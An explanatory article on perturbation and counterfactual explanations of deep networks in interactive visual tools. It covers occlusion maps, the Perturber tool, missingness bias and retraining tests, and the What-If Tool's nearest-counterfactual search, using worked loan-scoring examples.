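# Explaining deep networks by changing them: perturbation and counterfactual methods in interactive visual tools

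## Explaining a network by changing it and watching the result

Deep networks, the computer models behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, give answers without reasons. A network that labels a scan as diseased outputs a probability, but the calculation behind it is too long for anyone to follow. Perturbation and counterfactual methods investigate a network by changing its input or a value inside it, running it again and comparing the two outputs. Interactive visual tools let a clinician or an engineer run these experiments on screen with a mouse. Some tools let the user choose the change, while others search for one that would have produced a different answer.

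This kind of experiment is unusually easy on a computer. A user who wants to know what a network would have answered without one word of a sentence can delete the word, whereas doctors need a trial to learn how patients would have fared without a drug. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) makes this point about automated decisions in general, but adds that the result concerns the system and may reveal nothing about causes in the outside world. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of somebody who believes a person is trustworthy because the person is a Capricorn. A different star sign would change the belief, so the star sign explains the belief, even though it has no bearing on who deserves trust.

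### What a deep network computes

A neuron, the smallest part of a network, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a non-linear function (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023, *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*). The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. The last layer's activations are the network's output. If the network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, the output is three probabilities, one for each class.

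The weights are set by training. An algorithm feeds the network batches of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Most tools in this field are used after training, when the weights no longer change.

Anyone who has the model can feed in any input and print the activations at every layer, but the full printout is nearly useless because it contains too many numbers to interpret. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, describe high-performing models as having millions of learned parameters and many non-linear steps. Later models have far more parameters.

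### One applicant and two ways to a yes

A single neuron, on the other hand, is small enough to work by hand. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with the formula

z = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt − 1

where income and debt are in thousands of pounds. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns z into a probability that the applicant will repay. It squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and at z = 0 it gives exactly 0.5. The lender approves at 0.5 or above. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 has z = 1.6 − 1.0 − 1 = −0.4, which makes the probability 0.40, and the lender refuses.

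Raising the income by one thousand and leaving the debt unchanged gives a new z of −0.36 and raises the probability from 0.401 to 0.411, about one percentage point. Lowering the debt by one thousand instead raises it slightly more, by 1.2 points. The lender still refuses in both cases. Each of these is a perturbation, a change made deliberately to see how the output responds. Even a perturbation that barely moves the output is useful, because it shows that the output depends little on that change, at least for this applicant.

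To find a counterfactual, the applicant starts with the answer they want and looks for a changed application that would get it. Here z has to rise to 0, which takes an income of 50 if the debt stays at 20, or a debt of 12 if the income stays at 40.

| Application | Income | Debt | z | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 40 | 20 | −0.40 | 0.40 | refuse |
| Small perturbation | 41 | 20 | −0.36 | 0.41 | refuse |
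| Counterfactual by income | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | approve |
| Counterfactual by debt | 40 | 12 | 0 | 0.50 | approve |
| Counterfactual by both | 45 | 16 | 0 | 0.50 | approve |

Changing the income by ten thousand would have altered the decision, and so would changing the debt by eight thousand. Both are correct explanations, and Wachter and colleagues expect that one decision can have many. In their own example, an applicant is told that a loan was refused because of an income of £30,000, and that £45,000 would have secured it. The general form is a statement that certain variables had certain values and led to one score, and that other values would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed constant. The last row of the table gives another explanation, in which half of each change is enough when the two are made together. Fernández-Loría and colleagues would accept this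 one too. They require that the set of changes alter the decision and that no smaller part of the set do so alone, and neither an income of 45 nor a debt of 16 reaches the threshold without the other.

Choosing the smallest change breaks the tie only if we first decide how to measure size. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) frames the counterfactual question as finding the minimal change to the input features that would change the prediction. In pounds, cutting the debt is the smaller change, at eight thousand against ten thousand for raising the income. As a share of what the applicant has now, raising the income is smaller, at 25% against 40%. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure open and think that several different counterfactuals will often help a person more than the single closest one, since the useful change depends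 on what that person can alter. They also suggest changing related variables together, because people's circumstances don't usually change one at a time. A higher income may come with a new career, for example, and a counterfactual that includes both describes a life someone could lead.

The distinction between trying a change and searching for one applies well beyond loans. *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the workflows in 134 papers on interactive analysis tools. In one recurring pattern, the user changes a value and the system reruns the model. In another, the user sets a goal and some limits, and the system searches for inputs that meet them. *PRAXA* classes counterfactuals as a special case of this second pattern, where the goal is to find the smallest change that produces a different output. The search can also have other goals. For example, GAM Coach, a tool for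 loan applicants, lets a person limit the loan amount to a range such as $25,000 to $40,000, then searches that range for the highest chance of approval.

### Scores for features, and explanations of one case or all

Feature attribution, probably the best-known kind of explanation, gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For the loan neuron, the simplest version multiplies each value by its weight, which gives +1.6 for income and −1.0 for debt. Scores are harder to compute in a deep network, and perturbation is one way to get them. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes LIME, a widely used method that adds a little noise to an input to make many similar inputs, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. LIME reports the formula's weights as the scores. Attribution scores can therefore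 be a way to summarize the results of perturbation.

Importance scores, however, do not show which changes would reverse a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a refused applicant who learns that income and loan amount were the two most important features. The applicant still cannot tell whether changing one of them would have been enough, or whether even changing both would have fallen short. A feature can also affect the probability without affecting the decision. An applicant to the lender above with an income of 100 and a debt of 20 has a probability of 0.88. Paying off the whole debt would raise it to 0.95, but the lender was going to approve the loan anyway. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not fault attribution methods for this, because these methods were designed to explain predictions, not the decisions people base on them.

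Counterfactuals can also be used to score features. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proposes two scores. The first measures how necessary a feature's value is to the output by letting a search change only that feature and counting how often it finds a different output. The second measures how sufficient the value is by holding the feature fixed, letting everything else vary, and measuring how much that reduces the number of counterfactuals. For the applicant with income 40 and debt 20, income is necessary in this sense because changing it alone can reverse the refusal, but it is not sufficient because lowering the debt can reverse it too. For an applicant with an income of 20, z is −0.2 even with no debt, so the income is sufficient for refusal.

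Liao and Varshney sort the methods by the questions people ask, using a list that grew out of interviews with 20 designers about 16 machine learning applications. "Why this prediction?" calls for attribution. "What if the input changed?" calls for a perturbation, and making the change by hand in an interface and reading off the new result is usually called what-if analysis. "How to be that?", meaning what to change to get a different prediction, calls for a counterfactual. The list also includes how much can change before the answer stops holding, which approved borrowers would ask more often than loan applicants.

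All of these answers can be local, covering one input, or global, describing the model's behaviour across a whole dataset or some other wide range of inputs. The finding that an extra thousand pounds of income adds one percentage point is local and doesn't hold for every applicant. For an applicant with the same debt and an income of 150, the probability is already 0.98, and the extra thousand adds less than a tenth of a point. The loan neuron's formula is a short global explanation: the neuron approves whenever 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt is at least 1. A deep network has no global explanation that short, so researchers train a simpler model to imitate it, or plot the average effect of one feature over many inputs. Liao and Varshney warn that such plots leave out the interactions between features. Most of the familiar attribution methods give only local explanations. *explAIner* (Spinner,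 Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) lists LIME, saliency maps (pictures that highlight the influential pixels) and occlusion, which covers part of an image, as local methods.

### What an interactive display adds

An explanation algorithm by itself takes an input and returns a heatmap or a list of scores. In visual analytics, a person reasons with the help of interactive displays connected to automatic computation. Much of the practical difference comes from selection and linked views. For example, a tool might show a whole dataset in a scatter plot. When the user draws a loop around a cluster, neighbouring panels switch to the attribution scores for the selected cases, so a method that explains one case at a time starts to provide some information about a group.

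These displays also let a user check an explanation. La Rosa and colleagues describe VisLRPDesigner, a tool that colours each pixel of an image by its contribution to the prediction. A user who doubts the colours can brush over pixels to remove them and see whether the network's output changes as the colours suggest. This is a small test of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

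Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues, in *Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics*, describe this kind of work as a set of loops. In the exploration loop, a person acts on the display and notices something, which prompts another action. In the verification loop, the person works out what the observation means for the problem, forms a hypothesis and picks the next action to test it. With the loan model, this could take half a minute. A user drags the income slider up from 40, sees the refusal change to an approval at 50, and concludes that the lender refuses everyone who earns less. To check, the user returns the income to 40 and lowers the debt. When the debt reaches 12, the model approves the loan, which disproves the hypothesis.

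A printed explanation of the original refusal might not have corrected that mistake. In *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019) cite earlier research in which a few fixed examples gave people a wrong idea of a model's limits. They value interaction because it lets people test many hypotheses in one sitting. But the user chooses the tests, so someone who never moves the debt slider will keep the mistaken belief about income.

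### Looking, changing the input, changing the model

La Rosa and colleagues sort tools into three levels by how much they let a user change. In passive observation, the user can zoom, filter, select cases and move between layers, but cannot alter the data or the model. More than half of the 67 systems surveyed offer only this. In interactive input observation, the user can edit an input or create a new one, for instance by deleting part of an image to see whether the prediction changes. In interactive model observation, the user can change the model's internals by switching off neurons, overwriting activations or adjusting attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly some layers draw on each part of the input.

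NLIZE works at this third level. The network it examines reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. According to Gathani and colleagues, a user can leave both sentences unchanged, shift the network's attention towards a particular word, such as "not", and see whether the decision changes.

La Rosa and colleagues adapted the levels from Gehrmann and colleagues, who put both editing an input and inspecting the internals at a middle level. Gehrmann and colleagues' top level is collaboration, in which the user's feedback shapes the model or its decisions. Collaboration requires a model with "hooks", internal variables that stand for choices a person can understand. Their summarising system has a hook for which words of a document are important enough to include. When a user rewrites the summary, the system infers which words it would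 have had to pick. Few networks have hooks, because the people building the model and the people building the interface have to design them together. La Rosa and colleagues require only that the user can alter something inside the network and watch what happens, so their scheme also covers networks that were not designed to be explained.

The loan model shows why someone would want to change a network's internals. If the weight on debt is set to zero, the applicant with income 40 and debt 20 gets z = 0.6 and a probability of 0.65, so the lender would have approved the loan without the debt term. This helps diagnose the decision, although applicants can't act on it because they can't edit the lender's formula. In a model of one neuron, a user could have learned the same thing by entering a debt of zero, since debt has only one route to the output. In a deep network, a feature reaches the output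 by many routes, and a change to the internals can close one of them while leaving the others open.

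## Covering or altering parts of an image: occlusion maps and Perturber

The simplest way to perturb a photograph is to cover part of it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this to check whether an image classifier was recognising objects or guessing them from their surroundings. Their classifier was a convolutional network, a deep network that slides small filters across an image. It had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures. They placed a grey square over one part of a photograph and noted the network's probability for the correct class, then moved the square and repeated the measurement until it had covered every part of the picture. Plotting these probabilities by the square's position gives a heat map called an occlusion map.

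In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's first choice became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, hiding the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most. A third example shows that a strong activation inside a network need not determine its answer. The photograph contained both human faces and a dog. The most active feature detector in the network's fifth layer responded to the faces, but the probability of the correct class fell when the square hid the dog.

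### From drops in probability to a heat map

The score for each position is a subtraction. If p(x) is the probability of the chosen class for image x, then

drop at position k = p(x) − p(x with the patch at position k)

Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of "dog". The dog's face is left of centre and a ball lies in the bottom right corner. We divide the photograph into a grid of twelve cells and cover one cell at a time with a patch. Each entry below shows the new probability, then the drop from 0.90.

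| | Far left | Centre left | Centre right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.00 |
| Middle | 0.87 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.91 / −0.01 |
| Bottom | 0.89 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.94 / −0.04 |

Covering the face causes the largest drop, 0.55. The negative drop in the bottom right corner means that the network became more confident in "dog". Hiding the ball there removed support for a rival class, and since the class probabilities add up to one, the probability of "dog" rose.

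*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) still uses this method. It moves a 5-by-5-pixel window one pixel at a time and gives each pixel the average drop over all the windows that contained it. On a 224-by-224 image, the size Zeiler and Fergus used, that would take 48,400 runs of the network, so a tool that has to respond at once needs larger steps.

Patch size changes the map a good deal. In the example above, a patch of two cells by two, moved one cell at a time, has six possible positions, and four of them cover the face. The top left corner, which scored 0.00 before, lies under only one of the six, and that one also hides the face. With averaging, the empty corner now scores about as high as the face. A very small patch might hide only one eye and leave enough of the face visible that the network's output stays the same, so the whole map looks blank.

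*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two methods that do not use a fixed patch. Fong and Vedaldi's method searches for the mask that lowers the prediction most, while penalizing masks that cover a large area or have ragged outlines. RISE applies many random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible.

The colour of the patch matters too. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks often mistake a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the mask is black. Grey works better for networks that saw grey patches during training. Zhou and colleagues filled the patch with random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). The 2026 study with the 5-by-5 window added random noise to the pixels, but a later step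 that clipped their values accidentally made the noise a partial grey patch by mostly turning the darker pixels into the average colour.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the choice of fill colour matters. They explained the same predictions using LIME, which for images switches regions on and off, with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the regions rated most important agreed across colours hardly more than random explanations would.

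### Perturber: altering a scene

A patch hides everything under it, so an occlusion map cannot separate the effect of a dog's outline from that of its fur. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a web tool that lets the user change such properties separately. The user works on a three-dimensional scene containing a dog, a vehicle or an uploaded model, and the tool renders the scene into a picture for the network. Each property of the scene has its own slider, so the user can remove the dog's texture without changing its shape, pose or lighting. The user can adjust more than 20 properties in any combination.

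| Kind of alteration | What the user can change |
|---|---|
| Geometry | viewing angle, zoom, position and tilt |
| Scene | background, lighting and surface texture |
| Shape | a gradual morph from dog to cat, or from fire engine to race car |
| Colour | hue, saturation, contrast and fading to black |
| Frequency | the balance between fine detail and broad shading |
| Spatial | the order of square tiles within the picture |
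| Adversarial | tiny pixel changes that an algorithm computes to mislead the network |

Two panels update as the sliders move. One lists the network's five most likely classes. The other shows a selection of neurons, each with a synthetic image of the pattern it responds to and a map of where it is active in the current picture. Since the network has thousands of neurons, the tool offers ready-made groups, such as neurons that respond to dogs. Adversarial changes are the only ones that don't appear live, because the first step of an attack takes about ten seconds to compute. After that, a slider fades the result in and out.

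The network behind these panels is Inception-V1, trained on ImageNet, and the user can compare it with a second version. One alternative went through adversarial training, which includes images altered to cause mistakes so that the network learns to resist small changes of this kind. Another was trained on photographs repainted in various artistic styles, which makes surface texture a poor guide to the class. Sietzen and colleagues started both from the weights of the ordinary network, so a given neuron keeps roughly the same role in each version and can be compared side by side.

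When Sietzen and colleagues removed the dog's texture, the ordinary network classified it as a piggy bank, while the adversarially trained one classified it as a Siberian husky. The ordinary network switched to a cat breed when they morphed the dog's fur into a cat's and kept the dog's shape, but not when they morphed the shape and kept the fur. It still classified the picture as a dog breed after they cut it into a 7-by-7 grid and shuffled the tiles. Earlier research had found that such networks rely on texture more than shape, so these trials mainly show that a user could have discovered this reliance with a few sliders.

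Sietzen and colleagues gave the tool to five machine learning researchers to see whether it would reveal anything new. Three of the five are co-authors of the paper, so their praise is weak evidence, but their observations about the networks can be checked. Three participants were surprised at how easily zooming or rotating the object disrupted the adversarially trained network's predictions. Two noticed that this network was sensitive to the background. It gave a race car only an 11% probability of "racer" on grass, and 7% on plain green. One participant expected the network trained on repainted photographs to handle blur worse than the ordinary one, but found that it did not for this scene. Most of the insights came from watching the predictions. The neuron panel helped less, partly because it takes time to find neurons that a given change affects.

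Sietzen and colleagues then tested two of these observations on a different architecture, comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. On photographs with misleading backgrounds, the ordinary network was right 22.3% of the time and the adversarially trained one 12.3%, while guessing would give 11.1%. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs too, so the backgrounds may not explain the whole gap. For rotation, they rendered four objects from seven angles and measured how much the scores of the top ten classes changed from a reference view. The scores changed more in the adversarially trained network for three of the four objects. This second test used Perturber's own 3D models instead of photographs, so it supports the observation less broadly. Even so, five people using Perturber's sliders had identified two weaknesses of adversarially trained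 networks that, as far as Sietzen and colleagues knew, nobody had discussed before.

### Lost evidence or a strange picture

A photograph with a grey square pasted over it, or an image of a dog without fur, is off-distribution, meaning unlike the data the network was trained on. When the probability falls, the change may have removed evidence the network was using, or the network may simply be responding to an unusual picture.

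When Jain and colleagues blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as things like "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because the black squares looked like a puzzle. This happened whether they removed the most important regions, the least important ones or a random selection. Across ImageNet, blacking out patches shifted predictions towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

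Missingness bias can also affect medical images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. An explanation based on that change would treat the irrelevant parts as evidence of a tumour.

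Covering a single small patch changes an image less than masking half of it. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) replaced pixels step by step, most important first, and tracked how unusual the pictures became for the network. Most of the change in the output occurred while the pictures were still fairly close to the training data. The objection is therefore weaker against a classic occlusion map than against methods such as LIME, which hide many regions at once.

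Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two causes by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with the average colour in every training and test image. A new network is then trained on the altered images, so they are no longer unfamiliar at test time, and a loss of accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried useful information.

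When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Retraining the network on equally damaged images raised its accuracy on such images to 63.53%. So no more than about 13 of the 76 lost points came from missing information, and the rest were lost because the original network hadn't been trained on images damaged in this way.

Hooker and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead, using an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features were informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it held steady until all twelve useless features were gone. When they applied ROAR to real attribution methods, three popular ones that score pixels by how sensitive the output is to them did no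 better than a random ranking, and often worse. Two methods that combine several noisy estimates did far better. The test did not include occlusion maps.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the explanation was about. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also pick up new cues, such as the positions of the missing pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurring a method's heat map improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. This seems to be because a blurred map leads to the removal of solid blocks, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after half the pixels were randomly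 removed one by one, and 28% after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed.

### A different reading of the objection

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that off-distribution inputs are a problem but think Hooker and colleagues misdescribe it. They argue that, for one trained network, there is no doubt that the confidence fell because part of the input was replaced. Asking whether the same picture would have had the same effect if the training data had included similar pictures is asking about a different network.

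Hase and colleagues argue that importance scores don't mean what people take them to mean. People expect a score to reflect what the network learned from its data. In their hypothetical example, a language model learns to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain one of its answers, a method replaces the word with a special mask symbol and compares the outputs. But the symbol never appeared in training on this task, so the model's response to it depends largely on settings from before that training and on the random numbers the training started from. The importance score therefore depends on them too.

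This argument seems the better guide to reading an occlusion map. The drop is real, and it may be exactly what someone needs to know to predict how a camera system will behave with mud on the lens. But it misleads readers who take it as a measure of how much the network had learned to rely on the dog's face.

Hase and colleagues address this problem by training the network on masked inputs. They add to each training batch a second copy of every text, with most of its words masked and the label unchanged. In their experiments, all on text, this made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and an average of 0.7 points less accurate on normal ones. Jain and colleagues did something similar for images by removing half the patches at random during training. The convolutional network's predictions then changed much less often when parts of a picture were missing. This approach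 requires retraining the network, so it cannot explain a model that is already in use and closed to changes.

### What to put in the gap

Some architectures, such as vision transformers, process an image as a set of patches, so the user can drop a patch without replacing it. Jain and colleagues found that this largely removed the bias. Even with large parts of the image gone, the transformer's prediction stayed the same or changed to a related one. But when Sridhar and colleagues tested a decision-tree model with built-in handling of missing values on tables of medical data, that feature made the bias worse on two datasets.

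Their own solution, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output scores. It multiplies the scores by a small matrix and adds a constant to each, with values fitted so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the clean one. A network with two classes requires fitting six numbers. On their medical benchmarks, MCal was often as good as retraining or better. The target remains "tumor" even when the mask covers the tumour, but this doesn't teach MCal to detect hidden tumours. It receives only the output scores, not the scan, so it can correct a general lean towards "healthy" but cannot work out what a particular mask has hidden.

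A third approach fills the gap with something believable. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, studied a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. They used an image generator to paint ice or water over the seals, and in 36 of 44 photographs the network then found none. They also cut out the seals and placed them in front of new backgrounds, including offices and cities, and the network missed them in only 42 of 660 pictures. Together the two tests suggest that the network responds to the seals rather than the surrounding ice. The generator also replaced seals with convincing boats in 20 of the photographs, but the network labelled half of those boats as seals. Small differences between generated replacements could also reverse the network's answer.

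A more basic weakness of believable fills is that they can hide the fault a test should find. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a user removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. If the user removes the dog, the generator fills that gap with snow too, which adds to the evidence the network relies on. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also limits replacement to half the image, because with larger gaps the generator often just adds another object.

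Picard and colleagues compared 11 fills, including black, average colour, noise and scrambled pixels. The fills that removed information well also produced the strangest pictures. The ranking of attribution methods also changed with the fill, and Picard and colleagues prove that this happens even in linear models. The loan neuron from the previous section shows why. Setting each value to zero makes income look more important, because the applicant has more income than debt. Adding one thousand pounds to each makes debt look more important, because its weight is larger. Neither result is wrong, because the first test compares the applicant's values with zero and the second compares them with slightly higher values.

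Picard and colleagues propose tailoring the fill to each network. An algorithm adjusts an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are close to zero, so the image provides no basis for an answer. This gave a better compromise than the standard fills. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, and the researchers conclude that no fill can be neutral for all of them.

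Sometimes the subject of the images suggests a sensible fill. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) fills removed parts of CT scans with the value for air, which already surrounds the body in every scan. It accepts that the result may be unusual input for the network because the removal then has a clear physical meaning. Where no such value exists, a user can at least repeat the test with another fill. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compared how people and AI models describe scenes after an object has been removed. It regenerated every altered picture with a second, quite different image generator, and the gap between people and models remained.

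## Editing one record and finding its nearest opposite: the What-If Tool

Tables are easier to perturb than photographs because changing a value leaves no gap to fill. A user can type in a different income and see how the prediction changes. Google's What-If Tool is built around such edits. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that runs in a web browser and needs only a trained model and a sample of data. It doesn't use the model's internals, so it works on a deep network as well as on a simple formula. The designers hoped to reach journalists and activists too, but users had to supply a trained model, so the audience turned out to be mostly students, data scientists and engineers.

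*A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a tutorial from the tool's developers at Google PAIR, uses records from the 1994 US census. Each record contains 14 facts about one person, such as age, education and marital status, and the model predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. After the user loads the model and 5,000 records, each person appears as a dot, blue for a predicted high income and red for a low one. Clicking a dot opens that person's record in an editing panel.

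The tutorial's example is a 42-year-old with a score of 0.472, just under the 0.5 threshold for predicting high income. When the user changes the age to 48 and presses "Run inference", a new score of 0.510 appears beside the old one, and the prediction changes to high income. The user can also flip a switch to find the nearest counterfactual, which in this tool means the most similar person in the loaded data who received the other prediction. In this example, that person is slightly older and has a different occupation, but is otherwise identical.

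The tutorial's model is linear, so the effects of edits are fairly easy to predict. Wexler and colleagues also tried a neural network with several layers on 500 of the census records. The network gave a score of 0.336 to a person with a capital gain (profit from selling assets) of $3,411. When they raised the gain to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991. But the nearest person with a high-income prediction was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. It looked as if either raising or removing the gain could change the prediction to high income.

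### One feature across its whole range

A partial dependence plot can settle this kind of puzzle because it shows the model's scores for many values of a feature instead of one. The tool holds the rest of the selected record fixed, sets one numeric feature to ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data, runs the model on each, and joins the scores with a line. For a categorical feature such as education, it draws a column for each common value. In the census example, the plot confirmed that the network treated a small capital gain as a sign of low income, but not a large gain or a gain of zero. About 90% of the people in the data had a gain of zero.

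Ten points can be too few. Capital gains in this dataset go up to about $100,000, so ten points are roughly $11,000 apart, and a dip around $3,000 could fall between two of them. The user can enter a narrower range to look more closely.

The tool can also draw a global plot, which averages the scores over every record. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) gives the standard estimate. For a model f and n records, the height of the curve at value v is

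PD(v) = (1/n) × the sum over all records of f(v, the record's other values)

Suppose the lender from the earlier example has three applicants, with debts of 0, 20 and 40 thousand pounds. Setting all their incomes to 50 gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so the global curve passes through 0.50. At an income of 75 the probabilities are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and the curve rises to 0.70.

Many researchers use "partial dependence" only for this average. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the curve for one record an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. Looking at both is useful because the global curve can hide a feature's effects. If a feature raises the score for half the records and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the global curve is flat even though the feature affects every record.

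### How the tool measures distance

To find the most similar person, the tool needs a measure of distance between two records. Wexler and colleagues define it one feature at a time:

- For a numeric feature, it is the absolute difference between the two values, divided by the feature's standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) across the dataset.
- For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the values match. Otherwise it is the probability that any two records in the dataset share a value for that feature.

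By default, the tool adds these distances (the L1 norm). The user can switch to the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared distances. In a programming notebook, the user can also supply a different formula, according to Google PAIR's *Find a Counterfactual*.

Dividing by the standard deviation can change which record is nearest. Suppose the refused applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 20. One approved person has an income of 50 and the same debt, and another has the same income as the applicant and a debt of 12. In pounds, the second person is nearer, with a difference of 8 compared with 10. But if the standard deviation is 20 for income and 5 for debt, the first person differs by 0.5 standard deviations and the second by 1.6. The tool would then pick the first person, so the applicant would think about income instead of debt.

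The choice between L1 and L2 can matter too, as a third approved person shows.

| Approved person | L1, thousands of pounds | L1, standard deviations | L2, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income 40, debt 12 | 8 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Income 49, debt 19 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Each column has a different nearest person. The third person is nearest under the L2 norm, despite several small differences, because squaring makes small differences count for very little.

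*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, likewise reports that the choice of distance significantly affects the results. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists several common ones, including one that divides by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the middle value. That one would fail on the census data because most people have a capital gain of zero, so the median absolute deviation is also zero and can't be used as a divisor. The standard deviation has the opposite problem, because a few enormous gains inflate it and make a difference of $3,411 count for less. This may partly explain why the tool chose a neighbour with no capital gain.

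The rule for categories has an odder effect, because a mismatch adds less to the distance when the records are split more evenly among many values. More than 3,300 of the tutorial's 5,000 records belong to men, so two records picked at random have the same sex about 55% of the time, and a mismatch in sex adds about 0.55 to the distance. More than 4,200 belong to white people, so a mismatch in race adds over 0.7. If there were ten equally common occupations, a mismatch in occupation would add only 0.1.

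### Two bugs and a police model

Wexler and colleagues report three cases of people using the tool on their own problems. In one, a machine learning researcher at a large technology company was studying a production model that predicted a number instead of a class. The researcher loaded 2,000 test records, edited some by hand, then checked the partial dependence plots. In every record the researcher looked at, the line was completely flat for one feature, which should have had a significant effect. The cause was a bug, unnoticed for some time, that kept the feature from reaching the model in live use. Wexler's launch post, *The What-If Tool* (2018), also mentions a Google team whose model was wrongly ignoring a feature, which may well be the same case.

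In another case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a health measurement from a patient's earlier measurement and other information. The first version almost always predicted higher values than the second. The engineer plotted the data and found that the later measurement in the first version's training data was nearly always larger than the earlier one. Faulty code had swapped the first and last measurements. The error rates had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the training and test data. The case shows that the tool's scatter plots are useful, but the engineer found the error without perturbing anything.

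In the third case, a group of MIT students trained a linear model on more than 150,000 stops by the Boston police between 2011 and 2015 to imitate the decision to search or frisk someone. The inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and place, and the officer involved. The students had not planned to pay much attention to the officers, but when they looked up nearest counterfactuals, many were identical to the original record except for the officer, date and time. They concluded that the officer was the most important input, ahead of age, gender and race.

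The distance measure probably contributed to this result. If the data stored the officer as a category and 200 officers had made equally many stops, a different officer would add only 0.005 to the distance. The search would therefore pick a record with a different officer over one with a different race, even if either change would reverse the prediction. The students had good grounds for saying that a change of officer could reverse it, and they could confirm this by editing that one value. Ranking the officer above race would require other evidence, such as a comparison of how far each input moves the score. The result also describes the students' model, and applies to the police only as far as the model reproduces their decisions.

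The two bugs are more convincing evidence, because the researcher and the engineer each traced a strange pattern to a fault in the code. But all three cases come from the tool's makers, who do not report how often people used it and found nothing.

### Impossible people and distant neighbours

A partial dependence plot changes one feature even when the result could not exist. The tutorial's age plot runs from 17 to 72, so its left end describes a 17-year-old with the education, job and marital status of a 42-year-old. In a more extreme example from *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), the method calculates a global curve's value at a height of 1.80 metres by giving everybody that height, including people who weigh 10 kilograms. These inputs are off-distribution, much like photographs with grey squares, but the method still averages the model's predictions for them with all the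 others.

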